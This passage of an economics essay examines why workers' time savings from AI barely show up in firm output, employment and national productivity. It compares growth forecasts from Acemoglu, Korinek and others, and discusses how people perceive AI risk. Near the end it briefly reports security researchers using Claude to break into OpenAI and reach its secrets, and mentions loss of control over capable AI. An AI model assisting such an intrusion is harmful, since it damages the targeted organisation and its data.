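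Chen and Stratton compared software companies that adopted coding agents earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all, using records up to March 2026. After adoption, developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of finished pieces of work rose too little to distinguish from chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The researchers found no sign that each piece had become bigger. Eastwood's summary of similar research, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, also describes developers whose code output rose much more than the amount of software they released.

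The third way to lose time savings is to create more work for a colleague. Suppose a developer saves an hour by accepting code that she hasn't read closely, and a reviewer then spends 40 minutes finding and explaining its faults. The company has gained 20 minutes, though the developer would probably report saving an hour.

Consultants and executives describe the same problem outside software. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports that one personnel executive at a private dinner described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. Some banks are holding back from larger changes because they might be liable if an AI agent spent a customer's money by mistake. Peck also quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who says AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to large American companies outside technology, citing their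 flat profit margins and revenue per worker.

Slok's evidence does not fully support his conclusion. If competing firms all save time, they may cut their prices, which would benefit customers but leave revenue per worker unchanged. Figures could also stay flat if something else cancelled out a 1% gain. In September 2025, Apollo published a chart that appeared to show large firms using AI less, but by the Census Bureau's newer question, their use rose from about 30% to about 40% between February and October 2026.

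Small firms may find it easier to benefit from AI because one person often does every stage of the work. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines a large Chinese e-commerce platform that built AI into the software its sellers already used. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, those who adopted the AI raised their monthly sales by 51.6% compared with similar sellers who didn't. The smallest firms gained most, and they spent less staff time on each order.

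That is a very large effect. The sellers who tried the AI may have been the ones who were about to expand anyway, though a second method designed to correct for this gave a similar result. The platform had also done much of the reorganising that factory owners had to do for themselves when they adopted electric motors, and its sellers did not have to wait for reviewers or committees.

### Hiring and layoffs

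Most businesses say AI has not changed how many people they employ. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. No change was reported by 95.7%, an increase by 2.3% and a decrease by 2.0% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers were nearly the same two years earlier, even though far fewer firms were using AI then.

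Chen and Stratton point out that some companies have announced layoffs that they blame on AI, while others have announced more hiring. These announcements are weak evidence that AI caused job losses. One chief executive may blame automation rather than falling sales when talking to investors, while another may keep quiet about automation to avoid bad publicity.

Announcements also leave out people whom companies never hired. In a January 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, British executives who expected AI to reduce their staff thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

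Among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). "Exposed" means that AI could do many of an occupation's tasks, so the figure doesn't show whether the firms that stopped hiring were using AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard could check that in Denmark. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell there too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots had cut back no more than others by the end of 2024. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) followed firms for another year and did find a difference. Measured against its earlier trend, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 was 6% behind that of comparable non-adopters after two years and 11% behind by late 2025. The adopters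 had hired fewer people but had not laid off more. The gap was widest in exposed occupations.

The extra year may explain why the two Danish studies disagree, since firms shrink slowly when they stop replacing people who leave. The studies also measured different things, as one counted workplaces that encourage chatbots and the other counted firms that had taken up any kind of AI. Bonin and colleagues' study is the strongest evidence so far linking AI to hiring, because it matches firms' actual use to payroll records. But the entire gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff, and small firms that rushed to adopt AI in 2023 may have been unusual in other ways. The researchers attribute only about a quarter of the job losses in exposed industries to adoption.

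American software firms, where AI has changed the work most visibly, show no clear loss of jobs. Chen and Stratton's data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment after firms adopted agents. Their estimate for engineers alone is much less precise and is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* concludes that the evidence about AI and jobs is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. Given the newer Danish results, that conclusion is a little too cautious for small firms.

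### National productivity

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures fluctuate, so the 2.1% increase from the same quarter a year earlier, reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is a better guide. That is faster than the 1.3% a year of 2005 to 2016 but slower than the 2.8% a year of the computer boom.

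Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most of the pickup in productivity began before generative AI had spread, and that AI's effect still looked small in June. They think a large and lasting effect is likely later.

Workers' own reports also suggest a small effect. If AI saves 2.2% of work hours and people turn half of that time into useful output, output per hour would be about 1.1% higher than without AI. Spread over the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, that is roughly 0.3 percentage points a year. Nobody could reliably detect a change that small in figures that swing by more than a point from quarter to quarter.

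Weak hiring makes productivity figures harder to interpret. Productivity rises when firms produce the same amount with fewer hours of work, whether because AI took over some tasks or because nervous managers left posts empty and asked everyone else to do more. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) raises another possibility, that the lack of hiring is holding productivity back.

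The national accounts don't help much because they have no separate entry for AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates its effect indirectly, from differences between industries. The main calculation suggests that AI raises productivity, but the result holds up less well under other assumptions.

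## What the gap means for economic forecasts

Records of output, pay and employment can't yet show how large AI's effect will be, so economists build forecasts from what AI does to individual tasks. The best-known method comes from the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who first circulated it in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a result called Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 2% of all the costs in an economy and AI makes it 10% cheaper, total factor productivity rises by about 0.2%. The forecaster adds up these savings over every task that AI affects:

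gain in total factor productivity = share of work AI could affect × share of that work worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of the cost

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists Acemoglu's inputs as 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5%. Out of every 1,000 hours of work in the economy, AI could affect 200. Once a firm has paid for the software and the trouble of setting it up, using AI would be worthwhile for only 46 of those hours. It would save 27% of the 46, or about 12 hours. Because wages are only about half of the cost of this work, the saving across the whole economy is smaller still:

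0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

The forecast productivity gain from AI is about 0.7% in total over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. If productivity normally grows by about 1% a year, ten years of AI would add about as much as eight months of ordinary growth.

### What drives the answer

In the same year, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own inputs into the same formula and got 6.8%, about ten times as much. The last column below shows how Acemoglu's 0.66% changes when only one of his inputs is replaced with theirs.

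| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of that work worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four | | | 6.8% |

No single change gets the forecast above 2%. The tenfold difference appears because the formula multiplies three moderately more hopeful inputs together.

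The first three inputs correspond roughly to what AI can do, whether people use it, and how useful it is to those who do. Surveys and trials of individual usefulness mostly help estimate the third input, the cost saved, which changes the forecast less than the other two. Two economists could agree exactly on how much a chatbot helps the average user and still make growth forecasts that differ by a factor of six.

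The share of work that AI could affect is also the hardest input to determine, because researchers define it differently. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. Goldman Sachs counted jobs exposed "to some degree," which came to about two-thirds of all jobs, according to Tom Cunningham's collection *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025).

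Acemoglu's inputs also predate current models and agents that work for hours on their own. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) traces the 27% to two 2023 studies, one of call-centre staff and the other of writing tasks. The 20% comes from researchers' 2023 ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which is a different kind of AI.

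Workers' reports suggest that the forecast is already too low. Its inputs imply that AI will save about 1.2% of labour costs after ten years, but American workers told Bick and colleagues that it was saving 2.2% of work hours by the spring of 2026. If half of that time became useful output, and wages are about half of costs, total factor productivity would already be about 0.6% higher than without AI, which is nearly all of the forecast's ten-year gain in under four years. Workers tend to overestimate their savings, so the true figure may well be lower, but they would have to be overestimating a great deal for the forecast to look too high.

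### Newer estimates from the same method

Most newer estimates are higher. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, extends the method to 2030 with three sets of inputs. It estimates that in mid-2026, its starting point, AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and people were using it for about a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work.

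| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those that people or firms do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Rise in productivity on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Gain in GDP | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

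GDP rises by more than total factor productivity because firms buy more computers and other equipment to do the automated work. Even the modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year gain by 2030. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and the 2030 inputs are assumptions. But their starting point is cautious, putting the gain so far at only 0.25% to 0.4%, about half of what workers' reports imply.

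*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* shows how easily this method can produce an inflated forecast. In its experiments, consultants, analysts and managers used models of different strengths, and each year of progress in the models cut the time for a task by 8%. Projecting that forward gives a productivity gain of 175.1%, which the paper multiplies by 19.9% of tasks and a 57% labour share to get about 20% over ten years. This calculation ignores whether the tasks are worth automating. It also uses a rise in output per hour where Acemoglu's formula needs a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. Working 175% faster saves about 64% of the time. Using that figure, and Acemoglu's estimate that 23% of those tasks are worth automating, reduces the gain to 1.7%.

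Anthropic made a different kind of estimate from records of how people use Claude. It first calculated that widespread use could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. *AI Economics* (2026), a comparison of the two methods, explains that Anthropic doesn't assess whether a task is worth doing with AI, because people who use Claude for a task have already decided that it is. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the estimate fell to between 1.0 and 1.2 points once the company allowed for tasks that Claude got wrong. Allowing for parts of a job that AI can't speed up brings it down to about 0.7. Even 0.7 points would be more than half of the yearly growth in US output per hour in the decade after the computer boom.

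### Is present usefulness a fair guide?

One reading of the gap is that AI's later effects will be modest, like its help today. The best argument for this reading resembles Karpathy's explanation of why AI is better at code than at letters. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) explains that Acemoglu expects AI to do well on "easy" tasks with a clear measure of success, but not on "hard" ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers. On this view, gains in copywriting are weak evidence of future gains in nursing. People would also move from easy work to hard work, where AI helps them less, so national productivity would barely change.

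This reading needs no assumptions about future inventions, and it fits the executives who see no effect on sales per employee.

The main objection is that the forecast leaves out the ways a technology usually matters most. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes its most important channels at the start. His calculation covers cheaper ways of doing today's tasks, but not new drugs or other products that nobody sells yet. A forecast made the same way in 1995 would have counted faster typing and filing but missed online shopping.

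He is less certain than the 0.66% suggests. In a comment for the Kent Clark Center's panel of economists, he wrote of "huge uncertainty" and thought the applications needed for substantial growth didn't exist yet. He allowed that future AI could be much better, but expected companies to take time to perfect and adopt the applications.

### Delayed gains

If companies need that time, AI could be of little use now and still have a large effect later. This is the J-curve argument, and the history of electric motors supports it. Korinek and colleagues also give a reason not to treat today's weak statistics as evidence against it. Their three scenarios differ by only a few tenths of a percent of GDP up to mid-2026, with almost all of the divergence coming after 2027, so an economy heading for 15% growth would look much the same now as one heading for 2.4%.

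There is also some evidence that gains are starting. Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and productivity* reports that productivity has sped up more in the sectors that use AI more. Without the retail sector, the link is more than twice as strong and less likely to be due to chance. But the group admits that leaving out retail is risky, because almost any weak pattern looks stronger without the sector that fits it worst.

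The main objection is still that the J-curve has no date, but the scenarios let us add one. The table shows how much of the economy's work people or firms would be doing with AI at each point. The 2028 figures are calculated from the paper's growth curves.

| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

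Someone who believes that large gains from AI are only delayed should expect AI's share of work to at least double by early 2028. If it has risen only to 2% by then, the gains will start to look small rather than delayed. Nobody measures this share directly, so Korinek and colleagues estimated their starting figure from Claude's usage records and the Census Bureau's survey of firms. A forecaster who used the same method in 2028 would at least have a comparable figure.

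### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", a term they also apply to technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect people and institutions to decide how fast AI changes the economy, as they did with those technologies, and they expect the largest effects to take decades even if the models improve quickly. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but products, customers and professional rules change more slowly, and the slowest of these limits how fast the economy changes.

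On this view, we should expect a compliance officer to find a chatbot only somewhat useful, because she received it long before anyone reconsidered who signs the filing. This view differs from the J-curve because money alone can't remove some of these limits. Paying for training, for example, doesn't change the law on who is liable.

AI Frontiers describes AI that reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists. A hospital that wants to use it still has to deal with medical device rules, malpractice law, insurers' payment codes and state licensing boards, and it may be unclear who pays when the software misses a tumour. Health care also takes a growing share of spending because it is hard to speed up, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. If AI mostly improves industries that are shrinking as a share of the economy, national growth changes little.

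The phrase "normal technology" can mislead forecasters. Korinek and colleagues use it for their modest scenario, in which AI adds 1.6% to GDP by 2030. But Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology, and it eventually transformed manufacturing, so someone who accepts their argument can still expect AI to have very large effects by 2060.

The main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that institutions give way when there is enough money to be made. Goldman Sachs expects investors to pay for whatever works and rules to adapt. AI Frontiers contrasts its forecast of 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year with the OECD's models, which barely reach 0.5. AI may also speed up its own spread by doing some of the paperwork that regulators demand. Much office work, such as answering customers' emails or reconciling spreadsheets, has no regulator, so Narayanan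 and Kapoor's argument is much stronger for hospitals than for call centres.

### Agents that do the whole job

The three readings so far assume that AI mostly helps workers, who have to learn to use it. If an agent can do a whole job, the employer decides whether to use it, and the worker's opinion of chatbots hardly matters. The compliance officer could keep using a chatbot to polish letters twice a week until her company gives the policy reviews to an agent.

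Suppose a worker spends 5 minutes asking AI to do an hour-long task, 15 minutes checking the result, and an hour redoing the task when the AI has failed. If nobody checks, each failure takes the company ten hours to fix, which she might not foresee from her own experience.

| How often the AI fails | Average time if a worker checks | Average time if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38 minutes | 185 minutes |
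| 10% | 26 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 3% | 22 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 1% | 21 minutes | 11 minutes |

As the AI's failure rate falls from 10% to 1%, a worker who checks all of its output saves another five minutes a task and may not notice. Meanwhile, unchecked AI work goes from being worse than doing the task by hand to costing about half as much as checked work. The company should stop checking when the failure rate falls to just under 3%. After that, the number of tasks it can complete no longer depends on how many people it employs to check them.

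Agents are still far from that point for most whole jobs, since human judges rejected about 84% of the best agent's freelance projects in July 2026. But a forecaster who looks only at minutes saved would see a smooth curve and miss the switch.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly make the economy grow about ten times as fast. The human workforce can't expand quickly because people take twenty years to raise and train, but companies can build more computers and run more copies of an AI worker. Those workers produce more output, which pays for more computers. In the model of this process in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth could exceed 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated, while growth above 30% would require automating 50% to 70% of tasks.

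AI could also do the research that improves AI. Everyone can use a new idea at once without using it up. If the number of researchers depended on computers rather than births, idea production and economic growth might both keep speeding up.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, make the main case against expecting such growth soon. Both economists expect AI's abilities to grow explosively, and they agree that a textbook growth model can produce double-digit growth. But they think reaching it within 10 to 15 years requires five things to happen together. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what AI makes, rather than on care, land or live performance. Someone has to buy all the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-assisted cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. And AI has to automate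 research well enough to make technology advance explosively. If each independently had an 80% chance, all five would happen only about a third of the time.

The second condition matters a great deal. Suppose AI did 30% of all work at no cost, but people needed that work and the other 70% in fixed proportions. Output could then rise by at most 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43), because even if all workers moved into the remaining 70%, their hours would be limited. Over ten years, that would add about 3.6% a year, which is huge but far below 20%. Epoch AI's much larger figure depends on how readily computers and extra equipment can make up for the work that AI can't do.

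The fifth condition may not be necessary, at least for a year or two of very fast growth. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 15.4% in a year, and nearly all the growth comes from automating office work. Faster research contributes almost nothing, leaving the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030. They warn that their model omits some of the ways research and automation feed each other, so faster research probably contributes more than the model shows. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the same scenario as likely driven by AI systems that improve themselves. In the model, such self-improvement would have to appear as a faster rise in AI capabilities, an input the researchers chose.

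### What forecasters expect

The most careful study of opinion is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and research groups, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

The working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the economists, on average, saw a 47% chance of moderate AI progress by 2030, which included running partly independent laboratories and finishing five-day coding tasks. They gave a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive. The other groups gave the two scenarios a similar combined probability, between 55% and 62%. Yet the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow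 by 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasts are typically 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

These experts therefore show their own version of the gap. They have high hopes for the technology, but their forecast for the economy is almost ordinary. In their written explanations, they mentioned the long delays before electricity and computers affected the economy, shortages of power and chips, ageing populations and trade wars.

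Asked to assume rapid AI progress, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, which would make the economy 25% larger than in the main forecast. The economists also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55%, and attributed about half of the fall to AI. Their 80% ranges for growth were wide, running on average from 1% to 7%. According to the working paper, experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive. Better models alone, including the newest ones released after the survey closed, may therefore not settle the disagreement.

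People who work on AI often predict much faster growth in public. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on growth of 10% to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30% or more. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises planning for years in which the economy doubles.

| Source | Annual growth | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median of every group | 2.5% | Forecast |
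| Forecasting Research Institute, economists | 3.5% in 2050 | Forecast if AI progress is rapid |
| Moll and Imas | 4% to 5% | "More reasonable baseline" for 10 to 15 years |
| Korinek and colleagues | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% in 2030 | Scenarios without probabilities |
| Amodei | 10% to 15% | What AI could bring |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | What the decade could bring |
| Douglas | 100% | Advice for the 2030s |

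One quick way to check these forecasts is to calculate how rich they would make people. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles an economy in 15 years, and 16.6% makes it ten times as large over the same period. Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders skip this step and generalise from their immediate surroundings. If so, they are making the same mistake as someone who dismisses AI because it hardly helps at work. However, the 52 AI experts in the institute's survey had the same 2.5% median as everyone else, so the boldest public predictions may not be typical of the field.

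The public's views are also inconsistent. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults about the separate inputs to a growth forecast. The median respondent expected AI to match professionals on six of eight listed tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. The answers of those who completed every question imply median growth of 5.3% in 2030 when entered into the model. Members of the public gave about half that, 2.5%, when the forecasting institute asked them about growth directly. The samples and dates differ, but it seems that many people who accept the inputs wouldn't accept the growth they imply.

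Some of the people who disagree have bet on the outcome. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet, agreed in August, on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, and Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't. At those odds, betting on explosive growth is worthwhile for anyone who thinks its chance is above 20%, so even the optimists needn't consider it likely. The odds are also an imperfect measure of the optimists' beliefs, since money may matter less to them in a world that rich.

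Over shorter periods, economists mostly expect business as usual. The Financial Times asked 94 economists in October 2026 about the next ten years, and 54% expected significant gains from AI in many or nearly all of the G20 countries, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes a survey of macroeconomists that closed at the end of November, in which the most common answer was that the next US recession would start in 2029 or later. Respondents thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending. Building data centres can thus raise growth for several years, and a fall in that spending can then lower it, even if AI doesn't make office workers more productive.

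### Which measures help with which forecast

Forecasts of assisted work and forecasts of full automation need different evidence. Most of the evidence researchers collect about individual usefulness helps only with forecasts of assisted work.

| Measure | Assisted work | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| How many workers use AI, and how often | Shows how far assistance has spread | Nothing, because a firm can automate the job of someone who has never used AI |
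| Hours that workers say they save | A rough guide, probably too high | Nothing |
| Timed trials with and without AI | The best guide, for the tasks and tools in the trial | Nothing, because a person does or supervises the work throughout |
| Time that workers spend checking | Shows what limits the saving | Shows how much a firm would gain if it could stop checking |
| Share of AI's unaided work that a client would accept | Little, because people can repair rejected work | Direct evidence |
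| Success on every one of several attempts | Some, because steady results need less checking | Direct evidence |
| Cost of each accepted result, including the failures | Little | Shows when a firm would save money by switching |

In Anthropic's usage records, Claude's success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about 3.5 hours when businesses sent it tasks through their own software, The Decoder reports. In conversations on Claude's website, where people could correct it as they went, Anthropic estimated that the 50% point would come at about 19 hours. The 19-hour figure is the right one for estimating how much AI helps a person who stays involved. The 3.5-hour figure is closer to what an employer would get after removing that person, and the two can improve at different speeds.

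Time spent checking AI's output is the most useful measure that surveys seldom collect. Gallup or the Census Bureau could ask workers what share of that output they pass on without reading it closely. A rising share might only mean that workers are getting careless, so researchers would also need to track how many mistakes get through. If the share rose while mistakes stayed rare, firms would be nearing the point where they could hand over the work entirely, even if workers still reported saving the same two hours a week.

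## What the gap means for public perception of AI risk

Few people read economic forecasts. Most judge AI's dangers from the news, colleagues and their own experience with a chatbot, and those sources often disagree. For example, a compliance officer may read that AI could eliminate millions of jobs or escape human control, but use it at work to make a letter more polite.

### Why other people seem to be at greater risk

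Psychologists knew long before ChatGPT that people judge risks to society and risks to themselves separately. In 1984, Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook proposed the impersonal impact hypothesis to explain why studies disagreed about whether news reports change people's sense of risk. It holds that reports mainly change how common or serious people think a problem is in general, not how likely they think it is to affect them. Their three studies supported it. For example, someone who reads about a wave of burglaries may decide that burglary is a national problem without thinking their own home is more likely to be burgled.

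The hypothesis fits polls in which far more Americans expect AI to cut jobs than fear for their own. It fits the trend less well, because in Quinnipiac University's polls, workers' fears for their own jobs have grown proportionally faster than pessimism about jobs in general. Either years of news coverage eventually affect how people see their job prospects, or workers have started to notice changes in their workplaces.

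Another explanation is that people are too hopeful about themselves, which the psychologist Neil Weinstein called unrealistic optimism. In a typical study, people rate how likely a misfortune is to happen to them compared with the average person, from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). The average person's risk is the average of everyone's risks, so unbiased answers should average zero. The average is usually below zero, and most psychologists took this as proof of optimism.

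Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, argue that people with no bias at all would give the same answers. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. Suppose everyone knew their own future, the 6% circled +3, and the other 94% circled −1:

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

Everyone in this example is right, but the average looks like optimism because the scale doesn't go high enough for the people who will fall ill. Their answers would have to be more than 15 times as far from zero as everyone else's to bring the average to zero. Small samples make this worse because they often include too few of these people. People also tend to overestimate how common rare events are, so more of them than they expect have no warning signs and reasonably rate their own risk as below average.

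By the same arithmetic, if AI were going to eliminate one job in ten and every worker knew which ones, the average answer would be −0.6.

Harris and colleagues ran five studies that allowed for these effects and found no remaining optimism. In two of them, people rated severe events as more likely than neutral ones. Their criticism covers only studies that ask people to compare themselves with the average, so it doesn't show that people are never too hopeful. Rare good events could be used to test for optimism, because the same effects make people look pessimistic about them, while real optimists would still rate their chances as better than average. A pollster could ask workers how likely they are, compared with the average worker, to double their pay because of AI. If most put themselves below average on that too, optimism would be a poor explanation.

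Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* describes a survey by SWPS University in Poland, which asked a representative sample how much risk AI poses to "you and your close ones", someone in the same city, a citizen, and "a person in the world". Perceived risk rose with each group. Women saw more risk than men, but the pattern was the same for both. Paweł Muniak, a psychologist at the university, attributes it to unrealistic optimism. He thinks people who expect AI to harm only others will see less need to learn new skills or support precautions.

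Age, education and professional status made little difference to the pattern. That supports Muniak to some extent, because if people were judging from knowledge of their own work, an office clerk and a plumber should have answered differently. But the wording may explain part of the result. "A person in the world" could be anyone, including people in the most exposed jobs, and it is reasonable to expect AI to harm someone. Jacobs also found that Danish and Indian workers saw AI as a greater threat to themselves than to society, which would be hard to explain if the pattern came from a universal habit of mind.

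The gap also predates ChatGPT. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) reports a survey of people in the United States and Germany, with results first released in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. A majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter worried about their own prospects. Disappointing experiences with chatbots like ChatGPT can't have created that difference, though they could have changed it since.

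### Whether using AI changes how much people worry

One of two opposite predictions is that people who find a chatbot disappointing will dismiss warnings about AI. Axios' *The three realities of AI* describes a camp of "doubters" who still think of AI as faulty chatbots and embarrassing mistakes, often because they judge it by an old or free version. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that much of the left has decided AI is something to mock and ignore, and so has little to say about a threat to millions of livelihoods.

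Mockery by left-wing writers has not made ordinary Democratic voters relaxed about AI. In polls, they are considerably more likely than Republicans to say that it is developing too fast.

The other prediction is that people who use AI a lot will see how much of their job it can do and become more afraid. Makridis's finding that frequent users are more afraid for their jobs fits this, though their occupations may partly explain it. Comparing users with non-users can also mislead in the other direction, because some people avoid AI out of objection to it. Their absence would make users look calmer than the public even if using AI had no effect on anyone.

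An experiment avoids both problems. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts and gave them three office tasks in July 2023: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged about half of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

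The people who used ChatGPT were no more afraid that technology, or a more tech-savvy person, would replace them. They were more likely to think that AI benefits them and society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit its use. This is evidence against the idea that using AI causes worry. It also doesn't support the idea that disappointment with AI leads people to dismiss its risks, because the people who became less worried had found the tool useful. Researchers could test that idea directly by randomly giving some people a weak chatbot and others a current agent, then asking both groups about AI's dangers.

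The experiment is limited because the survey took about half an hour, the chatbot was a 2023 model, and every participant already had an account. Someone who has spent a year handing more and more of their work to an agent may feel very differently.

AI use and worry about AI have both grown across the population. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that the share of Americans who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, while the share who never used it that way fell from 51% to 38%. In 2023, 49% of respondents to a Sentience Institute survey said AI development was too fast. In September 2026, 64% said so in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, though the two polls asked different samples slightly different questions. The people using AI more may not be the ones who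 have become more worried. News coverage, for example, could have raised worry among people who never use a chatbot.

Still, many users are wary. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all, so at least 21% must have used it without trusting it much.

Young adults are the clearest case of heavy use alongside pessimism. They use chatbots most, and Pew and Quinnipiac both found them more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on society and on jobs. They may also have recently become the most worried, though this is less certain. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that in a January 2026 poll, voters under 30 were less likely than those aged 65 and over to say that AI use was moving too fast. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported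 that by September, people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60.

Polls taken within a few months of each other conflict, so this apparent reversal is uncertain. In December 2025, a Fox News poll found younger voters more in favor of developing AI carefully than older ones. A YouGov (2026) poll at the start of June found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. Young people's worries may also have little to do with using AI. Employment has been falling among Americans in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI, and a graduate who can't find a first job has good reason to be pessimistic even if they find chatbots helpful.

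### What everyday use can reveal about danger

A chatbot's usefulness says more about some risks than others.

| Risk | What an ordinary user can see | How good a guide it is |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in work done with AI | Wrong or invented answers, if the user notices them | Fair |
| Loss of skills | Whether they can still do the work without AI | Fair, over months or years |
| Losing a job to AI | How much of their work a chatbot can do | Weak, since an employer may use a much stronger system |
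| Cyberattacks using AI | Almost nothing | Poor |
| People losing control of very capable AI | Almost nothing | Poor |

If a compliance officer has caught a chatbot inventing a clause in a regulation, her experience is a reasonable guide to the errors that would get through if her company stopped checking its output, because the system and the task are the same.

Severe risks depend on what the strongest AI systems can do, either on their own or for the most determined users. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in September 2026, security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI and reach many of its secrets about how it builds models. Anthropic said that AI now leads more than a quarter of its research and development work. Someone who uses Claude to shorten emails would not see either ability.

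The jagged frontier makes this worse. If Karpathy is right that technical skills have improved fastest, people who mostly use AI for help with writing would see little of the progress that matters most for breaking into computers or building more powerful AI.

Everyday experience also gives people little evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, ten years would pass without one about 90% of the time. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the yearly risk was 1% or zero should lower the probability of the 1% figure only from 50% to about 47% after ten years of harmless chatbot use and no catastrophe.

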